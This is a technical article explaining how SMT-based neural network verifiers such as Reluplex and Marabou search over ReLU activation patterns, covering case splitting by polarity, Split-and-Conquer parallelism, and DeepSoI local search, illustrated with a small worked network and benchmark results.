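# Case splitting, local search and conflict learning in SMT-based neural network verifiers

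## How a ReLU network verifier searches

Neural network verification means proving how a trained network behaves on every input in some range. A verifier takes a network and a property, for instance that the output stays below 5 while the inputs lie between 0 and 1. It returns either a proof that the property holds or an input that violates it. Testing can also find such an input, but it can't show that none exists.

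One family of verifiers descends from an algorithm that Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) presented in *Reluplex*. They tested it on ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The ACAS Xu prototype used 45 small networks to turn sensor readings about a nearby aircraft into advice such as "strong left" or "clear of conflict". The family's main tool today is Marabou, which began as a from-scratch reimplementation of Reluplex and has changed a good deal since, as Wu, Isac and colleagues (2024) describe in *Marabou 2.0*. Marabou still searches by splitting a hard problem into easier ones, and the number of pieces it has to visit largely determines how long verification takes.

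### Queries and activation patterns

These verifiers work on networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each neuron adds up the previous layer's values using fixed weights, then applies ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. A ReLU therefore has two phases, active when its output equals its input and inactive when its output is zero.

A verification query consists of a network and constraints on its inputs and outputs that together describe a violation of the property. If some input meets all the constraints, the query is satisfiable (SAT) and the network can violate the property. Otherwise, the query is unsatisfiable (UNSAT) and the property holds. For example, one ACAS Xu requirement is that a network should never advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead, so the constraints describe an encounter in which the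 other aircraft is directly ahead and the network gives that advice. Katz and colleagues checked two versions of this requirement, each on 42 networks, and got UNSAT every time.

A person still has to judge whether a SAT answer reveals a real problem. Another property required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. It failed on 35 networks, but the behaviour later turned out to be acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice.

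*Learning to Split*, by Swisa and Katz (2025), contains a network small enough to work through by hand. It has two inputs, two ReLUs and one output:

- x1 lies in [−1, 1] and x2 in [0, 1]
- n1 = ReLU(2·x1)
- n2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- y = −n1 + n2

The query is whether y ≤ −0.5 is possible. It is SAT because the input (0.3, 0.7) gives n1 = 0.6, n2 = 0 and y = −0.6. A person can find such an input by trying a few numbers, but a verifier needs a method that can also detect when no such input exists.

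The ReLU phases make the problem hard. An activation pattern is a choice of phase for every ReLU. Once it is fixed, each ReLU becomes a linear equation plus a condition on the sign of its input, the network becomes one linear formula, and a linear-programming (LP) solver settles the query quickly. The small network has four activation patterns, and n undecided ReLUs allow up to 2^n. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, which makes about 2 × 10^90 patterns. Many will be impossible (in the small network, n2 can't have a positive input while n1 is inactive), but these aren't known in advance. Katz and colleagues proved the problem NP-complete, so nobody expects a method that is fast on every network.

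### The relaxation and the search loop

Verifiers avoid listing patterns by solving an easier problem first. A relaxation is a set of linear constraints that allows everything the ReLUs allow and more. The usual one goes back to Ehlers (2017), whose *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* added a linear approximation of the whole network to the verification problem. Suppose the verifier knows that a ReLU's input x lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. Three inequalities then replace the ReLU:

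- output ≥ 0
- output ≥ x
- output ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l)

These constraints enclose a triangle on a graph of output against input. Its two lower sides are the ReLU itself, and the third side is the straight line joining the ReLU's values at l and u. Narrower bounds make the triangle thinner, so it is worth spending time on bound tightening, which derives narrower ranges for the neurons' values from what the verifier already knows. If a ReLU's input range ends up entirely on one side of zero, its phase is fixed and it no longer needs a relaxation.

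In the small network, the input to n1 ranges over [−2, 2] and the input to n2 over [−2, 1]. The upper sides of the two triangles are therefore n1 ≤ x1 + 1 and n2 ≤ (x1 − x2 + 2)/3.

If the relaxation has no solution, neither does the query, because relaxing only adds possibilities. The converse fails because some solutions of the relaxation are impossible in the real network. For example, x1 = −0.5, x2 = 0, n1 = 0.5 and n2 = 0 satisfy every constraint of the small network's relaxation and give y = −0.5, which looks like a violation. But the real network outputs 0 on that input, since the input to n1 is −1 and n1 must therefore be 0. The LP solver may return either this false solution or a true one, and nothing in the relaxation makes the true one more likely.

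A complete search, meaning one that always ends in a correct SAT or UNSAT, wraps a loop around the relaxation. Wu, Zeljić and colleagues (2022) set out the standard form in *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities*:

1. Tighten the bounds, fixing any phase that they settle.
2. Solve the relaxation. If it is infeasible, this part of the search is UNSAT.
3. If the solution satisfies every ReLU exactly, stop and return SAT.
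4. Otherwise choose an undecided ReLU, make one copy of the query in which it is active and one in which it is inactive, and run the same steps on each.

Step 4 is a case split, and repeated splits grow a tree. Every split fixes at least one phase, so each branch is finite, and the relaxation is exact once all phases are fixed. The query is SAT if any leaf is SAT and UNSAT only if all leaves are UNSAT, as Isac (2026) stresses in the tutorial *Verification of DNNs with Marabou*. A SAT search can therefore end quickly if the verifier happens to try the right branch early. To prove UNSAT, the verifier must rule out every branch, so it can save time only by growing a smaller tree or ruling out each part faster.

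In practice, the tree stays far smaller than its theoretical maximum, mostly because of step 1. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs was enough for bound tightening to fix the rest. The search was still slow. For one ACAS Xu property, it took roughly 1.5 million splits and 110 hours of computing to get UNSAT on 41 networks, and it timed out on four more.

The same paper compares Reluplex with Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, on eight simple queries with a four-hour limit. Gurobi solved three in about a second each and timed out on the other five. Its logs showed that the three it solved were the ones where it could avoid case splits. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds.

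### Repairing before splitting

Reluplex postpones case splits in the hope that most ReLUs will never need one. It stores the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables and temporarily allows their values to violate the ReLU function. The simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, finds values that satisfy the linear constraints. Reluplex then picks a ReLU whose input and output don't match and repairs it by changing one of them. If the change violates a linear constraint, simplex runs again. Reluplex splits on a ReLU only after repairing it a set number of times. Sources differ on that number. Katz and colleagues found by trial that 5 worked for their ACAS Xu experiments, while Wu, Ozdemir and colleagues (2020), in *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks*, give Reluplex's setting as 20. They also used 20 in their own Marabou runs, but lowered it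 to 1 for networks with at most ten inputs, where eager splitting worked better.

Repairs to the false solution above can succeed or stall. In that solution, n1 has input −1 and output 0.5. Suppose the solver repairs n1 by raising its input to 0.5, which moves x1 to 0.25. Now n2 has input 0.25 and output 0, so the solver lowers that input to 0, which moves x2 to 0.25. All constraints now hold, y is −0.5, and the solver returns SAT without splitting.

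But the solver could equally have repaired n1 by lowering its output to 0. That makes y equal to 0, which violates the query's constraint. Simplex may well fix this by raising n1 back to 0.5, which returns the search to where it started. Wu, Zeljić and colleagues point to this kind of cycling as a weakness of Reluplex, since only a split can end it.

These tools are often called "SMT-based", after satisfiability modulo theories. In an SMT solver, a SAT solver handles the true-or-false choices, here the phases of the ReLUs, while a theory solver checks whether the arithmetic permits them. If it doesn't, the SAT solver has to revise its choices. Network verifiers have followed this design rather loosely. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), who built the verifier described in *PICID* on top of Marabou, complain that most verifiers either mix the SAT and theory layers completely or keep them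 so far apart that little information passes between them.

### The first split in the small network

Suppose the verifier has found the false solution for the small network and reached step 4, and that it tightens bounds only forwards, from the inputs towards the output.

If the verifier splits on n1, the inactive branch requires 2·x1 ≤ 0, so x1 is at most 0. Since x2 is never negative, x1 − x2 is also at most 0, and n2 must be inactive. Both ReLUs then output 0, so y is 0. This contradicts y ≤ −0.5, and the verifier closes the branch without splitting on n2. In the active branch, n1 equals 2·x1 with x1 ≥ 0, and the witness (0.3, 0.7) lies there. The verifier may find a true solution immediately, or it may first need to split on n2, in which case both halves contain violations.

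Splitting on n2 first works less well. Its inactive branch adds only the constraint x1 ≤ x2, which leaves the sign of x1 open and n1 undecided. The false solution also satisfies x1 ≤ x2, so it remains feasible there, and the verifier may have to split again to eliminate it. In the active branch, x1 ≥ x2 ≥ 0 makes n1 active (Swisa and Katz mistakenly write that it stays undecided), so y becomes −x1 − x2 and the LP solver finds a violation immediately. A verifier that tried the active branch first would finish after one split. Which phase to explore first can therefore matter as much as which ReLU to split, at least when the query is SAT.

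A slightly different query on the same network, whether y ≥ 0.6 is possible, illustrates an UNSAT search. The initial relaxation allows it, with both inputs at 0, n1 = 0 and n2 = 2/3, so the verifier splits on n1. The inactive branch again forces y = 0 and closes. In the active branch, x1 is at least 0, which narrows the input range of n2 from [−2, 1] to [−1, 1]. This tightens the triangle relaxation of n2 and limits y to at most 0.5, so this branch is also infeasible and the answer is UNSAT. The two leaves cover all four activation patterns, and the verifier did not have to decide the phase of n2 in the second leaf.

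The example needs a split only because the verifier is restricted to forward tightening. If it could work backwards from y ≤ −0.5, it could use the fact that n2 is never negative to deduce that n1 is at least 0.5 and hence active, without splitting. Marabou 2.0 would find this bound because it repeatedly propagates bounds over all constraints before it starts to search. In larger networks, many ReLUs stay undecided after every such pass, and a poorly chosen split can leave two subproblems that are each nearly as hard as the original.

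A verifier built on this loop must choose which ReLU to split. One heuristic that takes little computation is polarity, which measures how evenly a ReLU's input range straddles zero. Heuristics that take more computation learn from the search itself or from earlier queries. The verifier must also do something at each search state before splitting there. Reluplex repairs violated ReLUs, while Marabou 2.0, as Wu and colleagues describe it, by default runs a local search that tries to reduce the sum of infeasibilities, the total amount by which a solution of the relaxation violates the ReLUs. When a branch ends in a contradiction, the verifier can move on, or it can work out which of its phase choices caused the contradiction and record them as a conflict clause, so that it never tries that combination again.

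## Choosing splits by polarity: Split-and-Conquer in Marabou

Polarity came into Marabou as part of an attempt to run the verifier on many processors at once. In 2020, Wu, Ozdemir and colleagues described Split-and-Conquer, a parallel search that divides a query into subqueries and gives them to separate workers. Good splits matter even more in parallel search than in sequential search. If one subquery is nearly as hard as the original, its worker takes nearly as long as a single processor would take on the whole query, and the other workers can't help until the search splits that subquery again.

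### The Split-and-Conquer loop

The search keeps a queue of subqueries, each with its own time limit. The search has four parameters: the initial number of subqueries N₀, the initial time limit T₀, the number of subqueries N into which a timed-out subquery is split, and the factor F by which the time limit then grows.

1. Divide the query into N₀ subqueries and put them in the queue, each with time limit T₀.
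2. Take a subquery from the queue and run the verifier on it until it answers or the time runs out.
3. If the answer is SAT, stop and return SAT for the whole query.
4. If the answer is UNSAT, discard the subquery.
5. If the time runs out, divide the subquery into N smaller ones and add them to the queue with F times the old limit.
6. Go back to step 2. When nothing remains in the queue, return UNSAT.

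Calls to the verifier are independent, so any free worker can take the next subquery. The final answer is correct as long as the verifier is correct and the subqueries from each split together cover every case their parent query allows.

In their main experiments, Wu and colleagues set N₀ to the number of processors, N to 4 and F to 1.5. They set T₀, in seconds, to 10% of the network's size. If size means the number of ReLUs, T₀ is about 30 seconds for an ACAS Xu network, which has 300. A subquery that times out at that limit is split into four, each with a limit of 45 seconds. If any of those time out, their children get 67.5 seconds each. The short first limit keeps a worker from spending an hour on a subquery that one more split would have made easy, and the growing limits give harder subqueries time to finish.

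A call that times out is wasted, because the search throws away everything the verifier did during it. For UNSAT queries, there is a simple bound on how often this happens. Suppose the search makes c calls and t of them time out. Every call works on a subquery that came either from the initial partition, which made N₀ of them, or from a timeout, each of which made N more. The search ends only when the queue is empty, so it has called the verifier once on every subquery, and

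c = N₀ + N·t

The wasted fraction is therefore t/(N₀ + N·t), which is less than 1/N because N₀ is positive. (Wu and colleagues get the same bound by counting the nodes of the search tree, but they assume that N is at most N₀, which is unnecessary here.) With N = 4, fewer than a quarter of the calls time out. For example, if three of eight initial subqueries time out and all twelve of their children finish, 3 of the 20 calls are wasted.

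This bounds the share of wasted calls, but the share of wasted time can be much larger, because a call that times out uses its full limit while one that returns UNSAT may take a fraction of a second. The bound also fails for SAT queries, since the search can stop with subqueries still waiting. For example, if all eight initial calls time out and the ninth finds a violation, eight ninths of the calls were wasted.

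### Splitting inputs or splitting ReLUs

Marabou can divide a query by splitting either an input or a ReLU. Input splitting cuts the range of one input in half and relies on bound tightening to fix ReLU phases in each half. ReLU splitting fixes the phase of one ReLU directly, as case splits do in the ordinary search loop.

On the small network, halving the range of x1 at 0 produces the same pieces as splitting on n1, because x1 is the only input n1 depends on. Halving the range of x2 at 0.5 fixes neither ReLU's phase, because the input to n1 still ranges over [−2, 2] in both halves, and the input to n2 ranges over [−1.5, 1] in one and [−2, 0.5] in the other.

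An obvious rule is to halve the input with the widest range, which here is x1. Marabou also had a more elaborate rule that ran the network on many sample inputs before choosing, which took considerable time. Wu and colleagues found that both rules work reasonably well on networks with a few inputs, but not on networks with hundreds.

Suppose a first-layer neuron computes a weighted sum of d inputs, all with equally wide ranges and weights of equal size. Halving one input's range narrows the neuron's range by a fraction 1/(2d). With the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network, that is 10%, which may well push one end of the range past zero. With the 784 pixels of a small image, it is about 0.06%, and almost no ReLU changes status. The verifier then has to halve many inputs before it gains anything, and the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of inputs halved, as *Neural Network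 Verification with PyRAT* (2024) points out. Halving every input once makes 32 pieces for five inputs and about 10^236 for 784. A ReLU split avoids this because it puts a single condition on a weighted sum of many inputs.

Input splitting has the advantage that narrower inputs let the verifier recompute tighter bounds at every layer, whereas fixing a ReLU doesn't easily tighten the layers before it. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) makes this argument and reports an independent comparison. On the ACAS Xu networks, halving the widest input and splitting on the first undecided ReLU performed about equally well. On image networks with 784 inputs, even a version of input splitting that estimated the benefit of halving each input before choosing one did far worse than a mixed-integer programming solver. Scoring every input took a lot of computation, and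 the inputs were only a small share of the available splits, since the larger network had 4,804 ReLUs.

But most of the ReLU-splitting methods in that comparison did even worse. Reluplex, Planet (Ehlers's verifier) and the version that took the first undecided ReLU solved none of the easy image queries within 100 seconds, while the clever input splitting solved some. The ReLU-splitting method that did well, BaBSR, scored each ReLU by a quick estimate of how much splitting on it would improve the output bound. Splitting on ReLUs instead of inputs therefore isn't enough on a large network if the verifier chooses the ReLUs badly.

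### Polarity

In a parallel search, a split should produce subqueries that take little time in total and about the same time each. Wu and colleagues give an example in which splitting on one ReLU produces subqueries that take 10 and 300 seconds, and splitting on another produces subqueries that take 150 and 160. The total is 310 seconds either way, but two workers finish in 300 seconds after the first split and in 160 after the second. Wu and colleagues also observed that many splits produce a subquery that takes at least as long as the original query.

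Nobody knows these times in advance, so the verifier needs a cheap substitute. For a ReLU whose input lies between a and b, with a negative and b positive, the polarity is

p = (a + b)/(b − a)

The polarity p runs from −1, when almost the whole range is negative, to 1, when almost all of it is positive, and is 0 when the range is symmetric about zero. The verifier already stores a and b for its relaxation, so computing p takes very little extra computation. Every network input must have finite bounds, which verification queries normally supply.

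Amir, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks*, illustrate why polarities near 0 are attractive. If the input ranges over [−10, 10], each phase keeps half of the range, so the two subqueries should be roughly balanced. If it ranges over [−10, 1], the polarity is about −0.82. The positive phase then narrows the range from a width of 11 to 1, which may tighten many other bounds. The negative phase keeps a width of 10 and may leave most of the work undone.

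The choice of split also depends on a ReLU's position in the network. A ReLU in an early layer feeds more of the other ReLUs, so fixing it can let forward bound tightening improve more of their bounds. Wu and colleagues therefore consider only the first k% of the undecided ReLUs, counting from the input side, and split on the one whose polarity is closest to 0. They set k to 5, so on an ACAS Xu network with all 300 ReLUs undecided, the verifier compares only 15 candidates, all in the first layer, which has 50 ReLUs.

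Both ReLUs in the small network are in the same layer, and 5% of two is less than one, so it makes sense to compare them directly. The input to n1 ranges over [−2, 2] and has polarity (−2 + 2)/(2 + 2) = 0. The input to n2 ranges over [−2, 1] and has polarity (−2 + 1)/(1 + 2) = −1/3. The verifier so splits on n1, which is the better choice for the query y ≤ −0.5.

But splitting on n1 works better mainly because fixing it as inactive also settles n2, not because the split is balanced. Polarity doesn't measure how one ReLU affects another, or how much a neuron affects the output. If n1 were ReLU(0.02·x1) instead of ReLU(2·x1), its polarity would still be 0, but it could barely change y. Restricting the choice to early ReLUs partly compensates for this, but it is only a rule of thumb.

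### Which phase to try first

Wu and colleagues also use the sign of the polarity to decide which branch to explore first. Their direction heuristic starts with the active phase if the polarity is positive and the inactive phase if it is negative. That phase has the wider input range, on the theory that a larger region is more likely to contain a violation.

Marabou at that time still used the Reluplex procedure inside each call, so the same heuristic also guides repairs. Choosing whether to change a ReLU's input or its output also chooses which phase to try. In the previous section's repair sequence, n2 at one point has input 0.25 and output 0. The solver could raise the output to 0.25, which would make n2 active, or lower the input to 0, which would make it inactive. Because n2 has negative polarity, the solver lowers the input. That repair led directly to a SAT answer, whereas raising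 the output would have increased y to −0.25 and violated the query's constraint.

The heuristic does worse for case splits on n2, because the width of a range is only a rough guide to where the violations are. It explores the inactive branch first, although only the active branch gives a violation immediately. The inactive branch covers three quarters of the possible inputs, but only about 19% of those inputs violate the property, compared with about 88% of the inputs in the active branch.

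Some ReLUs have no balanced split, and for these Wu and colleagues propose a preprocessing step called iterative propagation. For each undecided ReLU, the verifier temporarily fixes the phase with the smaller range, which looks easier, and tries to solve the resulting query within two seconds. If the result is UNSAT, the ReLU must be in the other phase, so the verifier fixes it there permanently. It repeats this for the remaining undecided ReLUs until a full pass fixes nothing new. In the small network, a trial with n1 inactive would return UNSAT and fix n1 as active before the search made any splits. The trials within a pass can run in parallel, and each success leaves fewer unbalanced ReLUs for the main search.

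### The 2020 experiments

Wu and colleagues tested all this on 680 queries with a limit of one hour each:

- 180 queries on ACAS Xu, four safety properties for each of the 45 networks.
- 200 queries on TinyTaxiNet, two networks that estimate an aircraft's position on a taxiway from a camera image. One has 2,048 inputs and 128 ReLUs, and the other has 128 inputs and 176 ReLUs.
- 300 queries on MNIST, three networks that recognise handwritten digits from 784 pixels, with 100, 200 and 400 ReLUs.

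For the TinyTaxiNet and MNIST queries, the verifier checks whether small changes to an image can shift the network's output. The sequential version of Marabou ran on one core with 8 GB of memory. Every other configuration ran on eight cores with 64 GB. These included Neurify, another verifier, which computes bounds as symbolic expressions in the network's inputs.

The table shows how many queries each configuration solved, with SAT answers before the slash and UNSAT answers after it. The three configurations with added techniques use input splitting on ACAS Xu and ReLU splitting on the image networks.

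| Benchmark | Sequential (1 core) | Input splitting | ReLU splitting | With direction | With propagation | With both | Neurify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (180) | 40 / 101 | 45 / 130 | 45 / 125 | 45 / 131 | 45 / 130 | 45 / 131 | 39 / 133 |
| TinyTaxiNet (200) | 34 / 141 | 34 / 110 | 34 / 147 | 34 / 147 | 34 / 149 | 35 / 149 | 35 / 146 |
| MNIST (300) | 11 / 140 | 19 / 78 | 22 / 181 | 26 / 183 | 20 / 184 | 29 / 185 | 27 / 153 |
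| All (680) | 85 / 382 | 98 / 318 | 101 / 453 | 105 / 461 | 99 / 463 | 109 / 465 | 101 / 432 |

The number of inputs matters most in choosing between input splitting and ReLU splitting. With eight cores each, input splitting proved 130 queries UNSAT on ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, and ReLU splitting proved 125. On MNIST, which has many more inputs, ReLU splitting proved 181 and input splitting only 78.

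ReLU splitting solved 554 queries in all and the sequential solver 467, but the sequential solver had an eighth of the processing power. We can't tell from these totals how much of the gain came from dividing queries well and how much from the extra hardware, or whether Split-and-Conquer would beat the sequential solver on a single core.

All three configurations solved every query for ACAS Xu properties 3 and 4, so their times on these two sets can be compared directly. On the 42 UNSAT queries of property 3, the sequential solver took 18,254 seconds in total, input splitting 4,900 and ReLU splitting 4,569. On the 42 of property 4, the times were 6,689, 1,468 and 2,205 seconds, in the same order. With eight cores, Split-and-Conquer was therefore 3 to 4.6 times faster than the sequential solver. If all eight cores were busy most of the time, it also used more processor time in total. This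 may not hold for harder queries. On property 1, the sequential solver finished only 17 queries within the hour, while input splitting finished 42.

The unequal hardware strengthens one conclusion, that dividing the image queries by input must have been worse than leaving them whole. Input splitting had eight times as many cores as the sequential solver but proved fewer of these queries UNSAT, 78 against 140 on MNIST and 110 against 141 on TinyTaxiNet.

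The experiment also leaves the value of polarity itself open. Every ReLU-splitting configuration chose its ReLUs by polarity, and Wu and colleagues didn't run one that chose them at random or by some other score. The MNIST result shows that splitting on ReLUs picked by polarity beats splitting on inputs, and the picking may account for a large or a small part of that. (Swisa and Katz later compared polarity with other rules for choosing ReLUs, including a learned policy.)

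Direction and propagation each let Marabou solve a few more queries. Combining the best splitting strategy for each benchmark gives a baseline of 101 SAT and 458 UNSAT queries solved, which the direction heuristic raised to 105 and 461. The heuristic was meant for SAT queries, where the order of the branches matters. Wu and colleagues suggest that it helps on UNSAT queries by changing the repairs, which in turn changes the order in which Marabou splits ReLUs, but a gain of three queries over 458 is weak evidence for this explanation.

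Iterative propagation raised the UNSAT count to 463 and lowered the SAT count to 99. That fits its design, since a trial fixes a ReLU only when it returns UNSAT, and on a query with a violation, much of the hour may go to trials that fix nothing. With both techniques, Marabou solved 109 SAT and 465 UNSAT queries. Propagation slowed it down on easy queries and helped only after about 500 seconds. In a separate test on 120 queries with 32 cores, longer trials kept fixing more ReLUs, but beyond eight seconds they stopped saving time overall.

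Marabou with both techniques solved 574 queries to Neurify's 533, and most of its lead came from MNIST. Neurify was often far quicker on the queries it could solve. It proved 133 ACAS Xu queries UNSAT in a total of 1,438 seconds, whereas Marabou took 53,717 seconds to prove 131. On those networks, Neurify splits the input region rapidly and tests random points for violations, so its SAT answers depend on luck. It found 39 to Marabou's 45. Neurify solved very few queries after the first 1,500 seconds. Wu and colleagues think this is because eager splitting makes the number of regions grow exponentially, while Marabou splits only when necessary. Running both tools would have solved considerably more queries than running Marabou alone.

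Wu and colleagues also ran Split-and-Conquer on Amazon's cloud service with up to 1,000 workers. The running time fell steadily until well past 100 workers and flattened only once it was down to a few minutes. This result is encouraging, but it covers only input splitting on five UNSAT ACAS Xu queries, chosen from the hardest that four cores could solve within two hours. They left the scaling of ReLU splitting, and therefore of polarity-based splitting, to future work.

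### Binarized networks and later versions of Marabou

Amir and colleagues extended the method to binarized networks, which save memory and energy by storing many weights as single bits. Instead of a ReLU, these networks use the sign function, which outputs −1 for a negative input and 1 otherwise. A sign neuron has two phases, like a ReLU, so Marabou can split on it, and the formula for polarity stays the same. Choosing balanced splits arguably suits sign neurons better than ReLUs, because a sign neuron's output is constant in each phase, while an active ReLU's output varies with its input. The two sides of a sign neuron's split therefore differ mainly in how much of the input range they keep.

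Their rule takes the sign neuron with the smallest polarity among the first five candidates, instead of the 5% used for ReLUs. "Smallest" must mean closest to 0, because a polarity near −1 would give the least balanced split. They tested the rule on 500 robustness queries for a binarized MNIST network, with eight cores and a limit of 5,000 seconds. Marabou solved 458 queries with polarity-based splitting and 218 when it halved input ranges instead. The hardware was equal this time, but the test again changed two things at once, because it compared choosing neurons by polarity with splitting inputs, not with another way of choosing neurons.

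They then applied Marabou to an XNOR-Net, an image classifier that mixes binarized layers with ordinary ones, which earlier methods based purely on SAT solvers couldn't handle. Marabou solved 203 of 300 queries within two hours each. The 138 UNSAT answers took 9 seconds on average and the 65 SAT answers about 22 minutes, which suggests the search was much better at ruling out branches than at finding the one with a violation.

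Later work gives polarity a smaller role. According to Wu, Isac and colleagues, Marabou 2.0 by default splits on the neuron with the largest estimated effect on the sum of infeasibilities, though Isac still lists polarity among the tool's branching options in 2026. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a polarity-based score in Marabou only to pick ten candidates. The verifier then tries splits on each candidate, two levels deep, and counts how many other ReLUs they fix. A split that fixes *a* ReLUs in one branch and *b* in the other scores *ab*/(*a* + *b* + 1), so a split that fixes five in each branch scores 2.3, while one that fixes nine and one scores only 0.8. This score favors balanced splits, as polarity was meant to, but it is based on measured effects on other neurons rather than an estimate from one neuron's range. Because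 the trials take a lot of computation, Marabou runs them only in the top five levels of the search tree.

Input splitting is still used for networks with few inputs. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) recommends it for control systems, using a verifier that can process tens of thousands of input regions at once on a graphics processor. Narrowing an input also produces a subquery strictly contained in its parent, so a verifier can reuse conflict clauses it has already learned, as in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026).

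Marabou 2.0 keeps Split-and-Conquer with both kinds of partition. By default, it splits input ranges if the network has at most ten inputs, and neuron phases otherwise. The 2020 results support splitting input ranges for networks with few inputs and neuron phases for networks with many, but they provide little evidence for where the threshold should be. The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs, the smallest image network in those experiments had 128, and Wu and colleagues tested no networks in between.

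## Local search on the sum of infeasibilities: DeepSoI

A verifier can search for a counterexample at each node before it splits. Reluplex did this by repairing one violated ReLU at a time, but a later step could undo the repair. In 2022, Wu, Zeljić and colleagues replaced these repairs with a procedure called DeepSoI, which adds up how much a solution of the relaxation violates each ReLU and tries to reduce the sum to zero. If it succeeds, the solution is a real counterexample and the query is SAT; otherwise, the verifier splits as before.

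### The sum of infeasibilities in linear programming

The sum of infeasibilities (SoI) comes from linear programming. Before the simplex method can optimise, it needs values that satisfy all the constraints. One standard way to find them is to start with values that violate some bounds and minimise the SoI, which is the total amount of violation. The SoI is never negative, and it is zero exactly when every bound holds.

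For example, suppose a = 2b − c must lie between 3 and 7, and b and c are both 1. Then a is 1, which is 2 below its lower bound, so the sum of infeasibilities is 2. Raising b to 2 raises a to 3 and reduces the sum to 0.

*Simplex with Sum of Infeasibilities for SMT* (King, Barrett and Dutertre, 2013) brought this method into SMT solvers. The usual simplex method in those solvers repeatedly picks one variable that is outside its bounds and moves it to the bound. Each move fixes one violation but can worsen others, so the solver may return to a state it has already visited. To avoid looping forever, solvers eventually switch to a rule that always terminates but is very slow on hard problems. Minimising the total violation makes loops much rarer, because once a step lowers the total, the solver can't return to an earlier state with a higher one. It needs the slow rule only when the total stops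 falling.

King and colleagues tested both methods in the SMT solver CVC4 with a limit of 1,000 seconds. The new method solved 636 problems and the old one 629. On the standard library of linear-arithmetic problems, the new method was slightly slower and solved one problem fewer. On a set of 18 problems about biochemical reactions, it solved all of them, while the old method timed out on eight. Each of those eight runs timed out during a single call, after an average of about 18,000 steps in that call. Such long calls are unusual. On the problems that both methods solved, about 95% of the old method's calls needed no steps.

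### Measuring how far a ReLU is from correct

DeepSoI applies the same idea to ReLUs. Any solution of the relaxation already satisfies the linear constraints, so only the ReLUs can still be wrong. Wu and colleagues define the error of a ReLU as

error = min(output − input, output)

A ReLU's distance from correct active behaviour is output − input, and its distance from correct inactive behaviour is output. Its error is the smaller of the two, and the SoI is the sum of the errors over all ReLUs.

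In the false solution from the small network, n1 has input −1 and output 0.5, so its error is min(1.5, 0.5) = 0.5. The other ReLU, n2, has input −0.5 and output 0, so its error is 0. The SoI is therefore 0.5.

A solution of the relaxation is a true solution of the query exactly when its SoI is zero. The proof is short:

1. The relaxation requires output ≥ 0 and output ≥ input, so neither term can be negative, and neither can the error.
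2. If the error is 0, at least one of the terms is 0. If output = input, the input can't be negative, so the ReLU is correct and active. If output = 0, the input can't be positive, so the ReLU is correct and inactive.
3. A correct ReLU has an output equal to its input or to 0, so its error is 0.
4. A sum of numbers that are never negative is 0 only if each of them is 0.

The proof uses only the two lower sides of the triangle relaxation, so it also holds for any tighter relaxation.

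To decide a query, it is therefore enough to minimise the SoI over the relaxation and check whether the minimum is 0. This is much harder than minimising the total violation of bounds, which is convex, so that going downhill from any starting point leads to the lowest value. The error of a ReLU is concave because it is the minimum of two linear functions. Going downhill on a sum of such errors can end at a point where the sum is still positive but no small change reduces it.

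Choosing one of the two error terms for each ReLU gives a linear sum, called a phase pattern, which an LP solver can minimise. Each ReLU's error is the smaller of its two terms, so the SoI at any point equals the lowest value of any phase pattern there. The minimum of the SoI is then the lowest of the phase patterns' minima. But n undecided ReLUs have 2^n phase patterns, one for each activation pattern, so the verifier can't minimise them all.

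The minimum of a phase pattern is 0 exactly when the network has a violation with the matching activation pattern. An LP solver could also check this by fixing all the phases as constraints, but the result would only be "feasible" or "infeasible". Minimising the phase pattern gives a number instead, and a minimum of 0.1 looks more promising than a minimum of 5. Each pattern also has n neighbours that differ from it in one term, so it is possible to search for a minimum of 0 by changing one term at a time and checking how the minimum changes.

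### The DeepSoI procedure

DeepSoI replaces the step of the search loop in which the verifier solves the relaxation:

1. Solve the relaxation. If it is infeasible, return UNSAT. If the solution satisfies every ReLU, return SAT.
2. Build an initial phase pattern from this solution. For each ReLU, count output − input if its input is positive and output if its input is negative.
3. Minimise the pattern over the relaxation. The minimum is the pattern's cost.
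4. If the cost is 0, return SAT.
5. Pick a ReLU at random, switch its term, and find the cost of the new pattern.
6. Move to the new pattern with probability min(1, exp(−β·increase)), where the increase is the new cost minus the current one. Otherwise keep the current pattern and count one rejection.
7. After T rejections, return "unknown". Otherwise go back to step 4.

DeepSoI returns UNSAT if it has tried every phase pattern without reaching cost 0, but trying them all is realistic only when very few ReLUs are undecided. If it returns "unknown", the verifier makes a case split and runs DeepSoI again on each half. The verifier also records how much each flip changed the cost, and can use these records to choose the next split by pseudo-impact.

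Step 6 is the Metropolis-Hastings rule, a standard method for random sampling that favours some outcomes over others. It accepts every flip that doesn't raise the cost and sometimes accepts one that does, so the search can escape a local minimum. Wu and colleagues set β to 10, so DeepSoI accepts a cost increase of 0.05 about 61% of the time, 0.1 about 37% of the time, and 0.5 about 0.7% of the time.

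DeepSoI sets T to 2, so it searches only briefly at each node. The values of T and β were chosen because they worked best on a subset of the MNIST queries, and were then used on every benchmark. A single β may not suit all networks equally well. The cost is in the same units as the neurons' values, so the same β makes the search stricter on a network whose values are larger.

Each flip requires solving another linear program, but only the cost function changes, so the LP solver can continue from its previous solution instead of starting again.

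### DeepSoI on the small network

The small network has two ReLUs and so four phase patterns. The table gives the cost of each pattern for the SAT query y ≤ −0.5 and the UNSAT query y ≥ 0.6.

| Term counted for n1 | Term counted for n2 | Cost if y ≤ −0.5 | Cost if y ≥ 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| output | output | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| output − input | output | 0 | 0.6 |
| output | output − input | 0.5 | 0.6 |
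| output − input | output − input | 0 | 0.6 |

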